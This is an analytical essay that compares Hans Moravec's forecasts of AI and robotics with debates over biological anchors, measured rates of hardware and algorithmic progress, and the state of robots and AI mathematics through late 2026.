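Yudkowsky could have found better examples in Moravec's earlier essays. The 1978 essay did give 2010 as the date for truly smart machines, but it based that date on an analogy with evolution. The 1976 forecast of thinking machines within ten years relied on the inference Yudkowsky objects to, and it failed. That failure is a poor test of the inference, however, because the cheap hardware also arrived late.

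The premise about 2010 is therefore a misreading of *Mind Children*, whose dates for capable machines were still in the future when Yudkowsky wrote. Critics can still argue that Moravec's reasoning committed him to 2010, since he thought a supercomputer of that year could do a brain's work. He had an answer, because he expected nobody to use a supercomputer for AI.

### Watts and operations

Adam Shimi, a commenter who defended Yudkowsky, thought the corrections missed the point. Yudkowsky was objecting that the method was unsound, and an unsound method can still produce a reasonable date. Moravec's text does not show whether the method was sound.

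Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra hadn't made. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and no better measure were available. AI would also have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and start succeeding at vision and speech just as its consumption came within a few factors of ten of the brain's. He thought computation roughly met these conditions but energy didn't.

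This is a good reply because it bases the comparison on a record of what programs did at each level of computing power. Moravec had collected such a record from computer vision. A chip can run a more demanding program if it executes more instructions, but not if it merely wastes more electricity.

The retina estimate also partly answers the complaint that brains and computers compute differently, because it compares what the two accomplish rather than how they work. But it covers only the retina. Yudkowsky's objection holds for the frontal lobes, because nobody in 1988 could write a program that did their work, so nobody could say how much computing power it would need.

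Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships for the year when ships grow as large as the Moon. With a little rounding, the trend in ship sizes gives 2052. The Victorian doesn't have the idea of a rocket, and building bigger ships wouldn't provide it. The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because larger ships got no closer to space, while computer vision, speech recognition and computer chess all improved as computers did.

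### Hardware or algorithms

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, wrote the most popular reply. Computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should use both but give computing "pride of place", because it had changed the most and because many software advances followed from better hardware. He said Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI was years behind Moravec's dates, and computer prices had fallen more slowly than he expected, but the AI boom had come when computers were in about the range of power Moravec had named.

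Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, answered that constant labour doesn't mean constant algorithms. Suppose an AI system's ability depends on the quality of its algorithms and the amount of computing. Researchers' labour determines how fast the algorithms improve, so they can improve a lot even if the number of researchers never changes. She asked whether, on a computer of any size, chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that rearranged its user's sentences, could compete with GPT-3, and whether the search method of traditional chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

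Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested how both could be right. Each algorithm, he suggested, improves with more computing within a certain range, beyond which extra computing helps very little. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well on a small computer, and a new algorithm mostly raises the upper limit of that range. Kosoy saw that this would make the brain a useful upper bound, because if researchers always find the best algorithm for the computers they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computing as it does. But she found it suspicious that ability should follow one smooth curve across completely different algorithms.

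Christiano offered some evidence from chess, which Moravec had treated as his best test case. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a program about twenty years newer. A team with the modern software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. A team with the old software and modern hardware could have won for much less than a thousandth of the cost. A fiftyfold improvement is 5.6 doublings and a thousandfold improvement is 10, so software supplied at most 36 percent of the combined improvement, measured in doublings.

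The answer changes if the target is the playing strength of 2015. At that level, the old software gains so little from extra computing that no realistic amount would be enough, so software looks far more important. Chess therefore supports Shulman on what it takes to reach a standard that programs have already reached, and Kosoy on what it takes to go beyond it, and no program had reached human-level AI.

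### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Cotra had included progress in algorithms, but later measurements showed that she had badly underestimated it. She assumed that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the measured factor at about 3 a year, and the yearly growth in computing used for training at 3.6. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other major input. In the formula above, if efficiency triples every year, a millionfold gain takes 8 years instead of 15.

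If computing power grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, algorithms contribute about 46 percent of the progress, measured in doublings. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports an informal estimate of 50 percent for this share from Anson Ho, who led an earlier study for Epoch AI, and a best guess of 55 percent from its author.

All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on a factor of about three or four a year, but they didn't all measure the same thing. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), got its figure of 3 from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects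 of cheaper hardware and competition. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for matching what other models can already do.

A study of 809 language models seems to give hardware a much larger role, but the small share it leaves for algorithms depends heavily on which two models the researchers compared. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Between early 2023 and late 2024, algorithms shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. The gain in efficiency works out at more than 3 times a year, in line with the other estimates. The difference comes from the 5,000-fold rise in compute, which is measured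 from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5. Training compute for notable models in general has grown about 4.1 times a year, which would be only 34-fold over the two and a half years of the data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explain why progress can't be cleanly divided between better algorithms and more computing power. An earlier study had found that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time, and found that together they raised efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that help more on bigger computers. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments,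 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated a ratio of about 77 for the largest training runs of 2017.

Suppose an LSTM's errors shrink in proportion to C^−a as computing C grows, and a transformer's in proportion to C^−b, with b larger than a. The transformer's advantage then grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). A laboratory that buys bigger computers each year will see its algorithms appear to improve relative to the LSTM, even if nobody has invented anything since the transformer. By this reckoning, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That figure is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which were tiny by the standards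 of 2023.

These results support Shulman's view that much of the progress in software depends on hardware. They also support Kosoy, because the extra hardware would have achieved much less without the transformer. Finally, they support one of Yudkowsky's criticisms of Cotra, which was that her rate implied researchers could match the 2019 language model GPT-2 with 2017 methods and about twice the computing. If the LSTM's disadvantage was already 77-fold at the scale of 2017, doubling the computing would have been far from enough.

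### Which method did better?

Christiano also asked what Yudkowsky was comparing biological anchors with. Calling them a trick that never works implies that something else works better, and Christiano thought such forecasts had done relatively well against the alternatives. He considered Moravec's view in 1988 more reasonable than Yudkowsky's views ten years later. Yudkowsky mentions in the essay that in 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He asks readers not to hold this against his later argument, which is reasonable because an early bad forecast doesn't make a later argument wrong, but this doesn't answer Christiano's question.

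In 1988, Yudkowsky would have answered "I don't know". That avoids false precision, but people who have to plan still need some idea of whether to expect AI in ten years or two hundred. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended a more modest use of the method, to set rough limits on the date.

Yudkowsky doubted that the brain's computing power could set even a limit, because that would require people to know how to turn computing into intelligence, and he suspected that they didn't. He guessed that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This claim was unusually testable for the debate. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that larger training runs had mostly continued to produce the predicted gains, without as drastic a change of method as Yudkowsky had expected.

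## 2003 to 2026: the forecast compared with what happened

In the 1999 schedule, Moravec's lizard-like robot needed 5,000 MIPS and was due in 2010. A computer that powerful became affordable about four years early. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites price data, much of it Moravec's own, showing that a dollar bought about 0.2 MIPS in 2000 and about 630 in 2014. That is a tenfold gain every four years. If the trend was steady, $1,000 bought 5,000 MIPS by 2005 or 2006. An estimate based on Moravec's 1999 iBook and 2008 MacBook puts the date at 2006 or 2007.

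Moravec later raised the requirement to 10,000 MIPS and then to 20,000, but on AI Impacts' trend, $1,000 could buy those amounts by about 2007 and 2008. It could buy the mouse-like robot's 100,000 MIPS by about 2011, nine years before that robot was due. The universal robot had not arrived by 2010 or by 2020, the date in the 2003 schedule.

### Why ordinary processors slowed down

Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Engineers could therefore double the number of transistors on a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter. Once Dennard scaling ended, heat limited the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, so manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up work that divides into parts, such as processing different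 areas of an image, but not a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) combined standard speed tests with chip prices to measure how fast computing became cheaper. Their rates correspond to the following doubling times for price-performance.

| Period | Ordinary processors | Graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
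| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four tests, and in one of them computing became more expensive after 2015. In the test of whole-number arithmetic throughput, price-performance still doubled about every six years.

The prediction in the 1996 articles that chip progress would last about another decade was nearly right for the speed of a single processor. The electron-wave switches Moravec expected have not replaced the transistor.

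Not everyone accepts that progress slowed. The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* updates Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar and finds an essentially unbroken trend from 1900 to 2023. Both views can be right if the chart follows the best machine of each period, because the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips can keep the trend rising steadily even as improvement in each kind of chip slows.

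### 10^14 operations per second for $1,000

A graphics chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Manufacturers rate it by how many multiplications and additions it can do each second, while a MIPS figure counts instructions of every kind, including comparisons and jumps to another part of the program. AI Impacts cites a fit to older computers in which arithmetic speed grew as MIPS to the power of 0.89. By that fit, a 20,000-fold increase in MIPS corresponds to about a 6,700-fold increase in arithmetic speed. This threefold difference is small here. The larger problem is that a graphics chip reaches its rated speed only on work that keeps all its units in use.

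The retina estimate makes the comparison fairer than it might seem, because detecting edges means repeating the same few steps on a million patches of an image, which is what graphics chips do best. Moravec had likewise rated Deep Blue by task, at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 for anything else.

Epoch AI measures AI chip performance in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10^15. That equals 0.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.75 × 10^14 on 8-bit numbers. By this measure, $1,000 of AI chips reached Moravec's figure for the human brain in about 2025, within his forecast of "before 2030".

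Other ways of counting give other dates.

| What the $1,000 pays for | When it buys about 10^14 operations per second |
|---|---|
| A gaming card, at its rated 16-bit speed | 2020 |
| Google's TPU v6e chip, at the company's own cost | 2024 |
| The average AI chip | 2025 |
| A share of a complete AI data centre | about 2030, if the trend continues |
| Ordinary processors only | after 2050 |

Nvidia rated its $699 RTX 3080 of 2020 at 119 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A complete system costs more because it includes buildings, power and cables. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each 100 trillion operations per second at that data centre cost about $5,000. Epoch AI found that price-performance for AI chips doubled every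 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the $5,000 would fall to $1,000 in about four years.

The last row starts from AI Impacts' figure for 2014 and uses the best rate Coyle and Hampton found for ordinary processors after 2015. It shows how much meeting Moravec's date depended on the switch from ordinary processors to special hardware. In 1998 he had told Dan Clemmensen that the advantage of special hardware was often brief. Moravec was about right on the date, but Clemmensen was closer on the kind of chip that would meet it.

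Computers still fall far short of Moravec's figure for memory. He called for one megabyte for each MIPS, so a human-level machine would need 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what his ratio requires for a chip of its speed. Moravec noted exceptions to the ratio, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte. But if a human mind needs a byte for each synapse, no $1,000 machine of 2026 has enough fast memory to hold one.

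### Affordable computers and missing robots

Computers reached lizard level on time, but the lizard-like robot did not appear on schedule, so the robot's onboard computing power cannot have been what limited progress after about 2006. Moravec's claim that computing power limits progress may still hold for training, because a modern robot's program takes far more computing to train than to run.

In 1993 Moravec thought a factory supercomputer with 100,000 MIPS could train the lizard-like robot's modules. Such a machine performs about 3 × 10^18 operations in a year. Helix, Figure AI's model for its humanoid robots, took 8.8 × 10^22 operations to train, almost 30,000 times as many. If the first robot needed training on that scale, his estimate was too low by about 15 doublings of computing power. From the iBook to the AI chips of 2025, computing per dollar doubled about every 17 months, so 15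 doublings take about 21 years, which is close to how late the robot is.

Training has also become much cheaper. A $1,000 computer of 2006, running continuously for three years, could perform about 5 × 10^17 operations. A training run of 10^23 operations would have needed about 200,000 of them, at a cost of about $200 million. On the AI chips of late 2025, at their rated speed, the same run needs about $12,000 worth of hardware. The earlier cost would explain why 5,000 MIPS achieved so little, though it doesn't prove that robots had to wait for cheap training, because somebody might have found a method that needed less of it.

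A lack of computing power doesn't explain why robots are still limited in 2026. Epoch AI surveyed models for robot arms and hands and found that the largest typically use about 1 percent of the compute used to train frontier models in other fields. It concluded that computing "doesn't seem to be the blocker", although the robots still struggle with dexterity and with varied situations. Running the models isn't very demanding either. Helix includes a language and vision network with 7 billion parameters, which needs about 14 billion operations to process each word or word fragment. A machine with 10^14 operations per second could in principle process about 7,000 of these a second.

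Experience now seems to be the scarcest resource for robots. Language models learn from text already on the internet, and gradientflow's *Robotics Is Becoming AI's Ultimate Testing Ground* points out that robots have no comparable supply of data. In 1998, Hanson had asked Moravec whether knowledge might lag behind hardware. By the 2020s the internet had largely solved this problem for text, but almost nobody had recorded the forces and finger movements involved in tasks such as opening a jar.

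### Vacuum cleaners, carts and cars

Moravec expected a home vacuum cleaner to create the first mass market for robots, and it did. His 1998 design, the "Dustbot", had twelve small cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer. It would measure the distance to several thousand points each second, build a three-dimensional map of the home and ask its owner how often to clean each room. An optional arm would let it plug itself into a wall socket.

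The first commercial success, the Roomba, lacked the computing power that Moravec thought a useful robot needed. iRobot launched it in 2002 for about $200. It spiralled across the floor, followed walls, backed away from stairs and turned at varying angles when it got stuck. In his encyclopedia article, Moravec credited it with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle". It succeeded because a vacuum cleaner that crosses the same patch of carpet several times by accident still cleans it.

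Roombas with cameras and maps arrived in 2015, two years later than Moravec's 2003 article implied. But vacuum cleaners didn't gain arms and develop into universal robots as he had hoped. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. A company that sells a cheap robot for one job can face so much competition that it has little money left to develop the next one.

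His own company, Seegrid, followed the plan more closely. By 2004 it was building vehicles that navigated using cameras and computers running about a billion operations per second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy. The vehicles do the kind of work he intended, carrying loads around factories and warehouses without wires in the floor to guide them. However, they remained industrial machines, and other companies made the consumer products he had planned to build from the same technology.

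Driverless cars are the most successful large robots so far. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries. This is Waymo's own analysis, but luck can't explain so large a difference over that distance.

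The same cars can fail in situations nobody prepared them for. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Moravec's lizard-like robot had the same weakness when it kept hitting its elbow on the cabinet. Waymo can correct the fault once and send the new program to every car, as Moravec's software company could have done. A car is easier to build than a universal robot because it has one job and needs to avoid touching things.

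### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots have the size and shape of the universal robot, and companies are now making them in large numbers. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The title of Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives a first-half total consistent with these figures. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) attributes nearly all of those shipments to Chinese companies.

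A Chinese industry report gives a much higher number, with more than 40,000 shipped by China alone in the first half (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Both sources give China a 97 percent share, so they probably differ in which machines they count as humanoid robots or as shipped.

Neither number measures how much work the robots do. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the others were for entertainment.

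Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which quotes that estimate, also examined the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots for warehouses. In the first half of 2026, Agility had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots. Nine sites had committed to using its machines, but its best-known customer had three. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, from a business it has other ties to, with deliveries starting in 2027. These figures cover only one company, but they come from a filing to investors, which makes them better evidence than a demonstration video.

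Moravec foresaw this split between walking robots used for show and wheeled robots that do useful work. He thought wheeled robots would win on cost because walking on two legs needed machinery tens of times more complex. In 2003 Honda was renting out its walking robot Asimo for $20,000 a day to appear at events, and Moravec noted that it couldn't do anything useful. In 2026 the robots doing such work, including vacuum cleaners, warehouse vehicles and driverless cars, still mostly have wheels.

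Reliability is still far below what his customers demanded. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the company RoboForce has reached a success rate of 99.9 percent. At that rate, a robot that does one task a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, fails about once every two days. To fail only once in six months of working days, or about 60,000 tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.998 percent.

### Learning from reward and from rehearsal

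Many of the methods Moravec expected only in later generations are already in use. His mouse-like robot was to learn from "pain" and "pleasure" signals that changed the weights of its options. Reinforcement learning works in nearly the same way. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Engineers today would call Moravec's conditioning modules a reward function.

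The main difference is where the robot learns. Moravec's robot would learn in its owner's kitchen, from its own collisions. Engineers who teach robots to walk usually run thousands of simulated copies at once, let them fall millions of times and load the finished program into the real machine. That program is a neural network that can produce any combination of joint movements instead of choosing from a list of options that somebody wrote, so if neither hand has room to chop, it may find another way to hold the knife.

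Moravec did not expect neural networks to do so well. In 2003 he called them the most famous learning programs but said that more specialised methods usually learned faster and better. He complained, correctly, that they needed huge numbers of examples to learn simple things, but this became less of an obstacle once computers were powerful enough to process that many. His own argument about computing power should have made him more hopeful about them.

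Moravec expected thousands of programmers to help build the simulated world in which the monkey-like robot would rehearse. The closest modern equivalent is a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC learned mostly from internet video, then from a small amount of video of robot arms. It predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Wing, an investment firm, describes two related systems in its overview *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*. Nvidia's DreamZero controls a robot with a model that first learned to generate video. Rhoda AI trains its model on hundreds of millions of internet videos and then needs only 10 to 20 hours of recordings from a particular robot.

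Moravec was right that robots would benefit from a learned model of how things behave, but he expected working robots to supply the experience needed to train it. Much of that experience came instead from videos people filmed of themselves cooking and cleaning. Video doesn't record how hard someone grips an egg, which may be why these models still have trouble with delicate handling.

As a result, robots' abilities have not arrived in the order he forecast. Robots in 2026 have parts of the learning methods he expected from the second and third generations, but they still lack the wide range of dependable basic skills he expected from the first.

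### Theorems before housework

Moravec expected abstract reasoning to come last, in about 2040. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

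*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results in the previous six months, 32 of the top 100 had been solved, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. Moravec's example in 1998 was a single algebra conjecture.

By late 2026 AI could prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, while robots still struggled in unfamiliar kitchens. Moravec predicted this order correctly in 1998, when he compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048, so that part of the prediction is still open.

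Machines learned to converse earlier than Moravec forecast. He placed social interaction beside hand-eye coordination among the skills hardest for machines to match, and expected machines to talk intelligently about any subject only once they had matched the most difficult skills. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and could do so before robots could reliably load a dishwasher. Programs can learn conversation from written records, which again suggests that progress depends on the supply of examples as well as the difficulty of the skill.

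Moravec got the order of his robot generations wrong. He thought a machine could reason about the everyday world only after it had a simulator that connected words to objects, and that this simulator had to come from robots. The proofs of 2026 are the weaker evidence against this view, because mathematics consists of exact statements and a program can use Lean to check immediately whether a step is valid. Moravec had expected programs to become superhuman at this kind of reasoning before robots could use them.

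The stronger evidence comes from ordinary reasoning. A language model that has never controlled a robot can predict that an unattended bathtub will overflow, or plan a dinner for six and suggest a substitute for the sour cream for a guest who doesn't eat dairy. Moravec assigned such tasks to the human-like robot of 2040. He doubted the Cyc project's plan to supply this knowledge as hand-written sentences, but he didn't foresee that a program could learn it from trillions of words that people had written for other reasons.

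The model can't cook the dinner. New language models don't help robots much, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). Robot makers use language and vision models to understand instructions and recognise objects, and small models already do this well enough. The full essay, by ameliakmichael, gives the example of π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, which includes an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Replacing that open model with a much more capable one wouldn't necessarily improve the robot's movements. This is almost the reverse of Moravec's fourth generation, in which the robot already had the skills and a reasoning program was added.

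The essay also explains how this could change. A sufficiently capable model might learn to control robots directly, or find much better ways to train them. If so, robotics could improve faster than its past progress suggests, and reasoning machines would help to produce mobile ones, the reverse of the order Moravec expected.

### Factory training and the price of a mind

Moravec was more accurate about how programs would learn than about who would pay for it. In 1998 he noted that speech programs took months or years to train, but that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated, and he expected factory supercomputers to do the same for robots. AI companies now train a model once on an enormous number of chips and then run many copies. Robot makers have adopted the method too, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs one 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots.

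Moravec had expected AI to wait for $1,000 computers rather than use $20 million ones. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending that quarter averaged about $110 million a day, or $20 million every four or five hours.

Moravec mistakenly compared the cost of the computer with the value of one worker. In 2003 he still argued that running a mobile robot on a supercomputer would have been pointless, because the robot could at best replace a driver who earned $10 an hour, while the supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. This is correct for a computer that controls one robot, but the cost of training a program is shared among all its copies. A $1 billion training run, spread over a million robots, adds only $1,000 to the price of each.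 Moravec had described both the expensive factory computer and the unlimited copies, but he didn't use them when he worked out his dates.

Training now also uses far more computing than anything Moravec described. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 9.5 × 10^22 operations in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). The table compares this total with several training runs.

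| Model or brain | Operations | Compared with 30 years of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, robot model, 2025 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.2 |
| π0.5, robot model, 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| Helix, robot model, 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 0.9 |
| Human brain for 30 years, by Moravec's estimate | 9.5 × 10^22 | 1 |
| GPT-3, language model, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 |
| Grok 4, language model, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,300 |

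Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. By Moravec's measure, a single brain would need about 160,000 years to do as much computing. The most powerful models of late 2026 have probably used more, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also found that the final training run accounts for only a minority of a developer's spending on research computing, so the total computing behind these models is higher still.

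GPT-3 passed the 30-year mark in 2020 and was not a human-level machine. Moravec's figure was for running a mind, not for creating one from nothing, so this doesn't show that he underestimated the brain. A baby's brain contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a neural network starts with random numbers. A language model also learns much more than any person could, including dozens of languages and most branches of science. The comparison also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, Grok 4's training equals only about five human lives of 30 years.

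The robot models are near the level of one such life, thousands of times below Grok 4. Nobody knows what a robot could do with as much training as the best language models get. Robot makers would first have to find enough experience for the robot to learn from.
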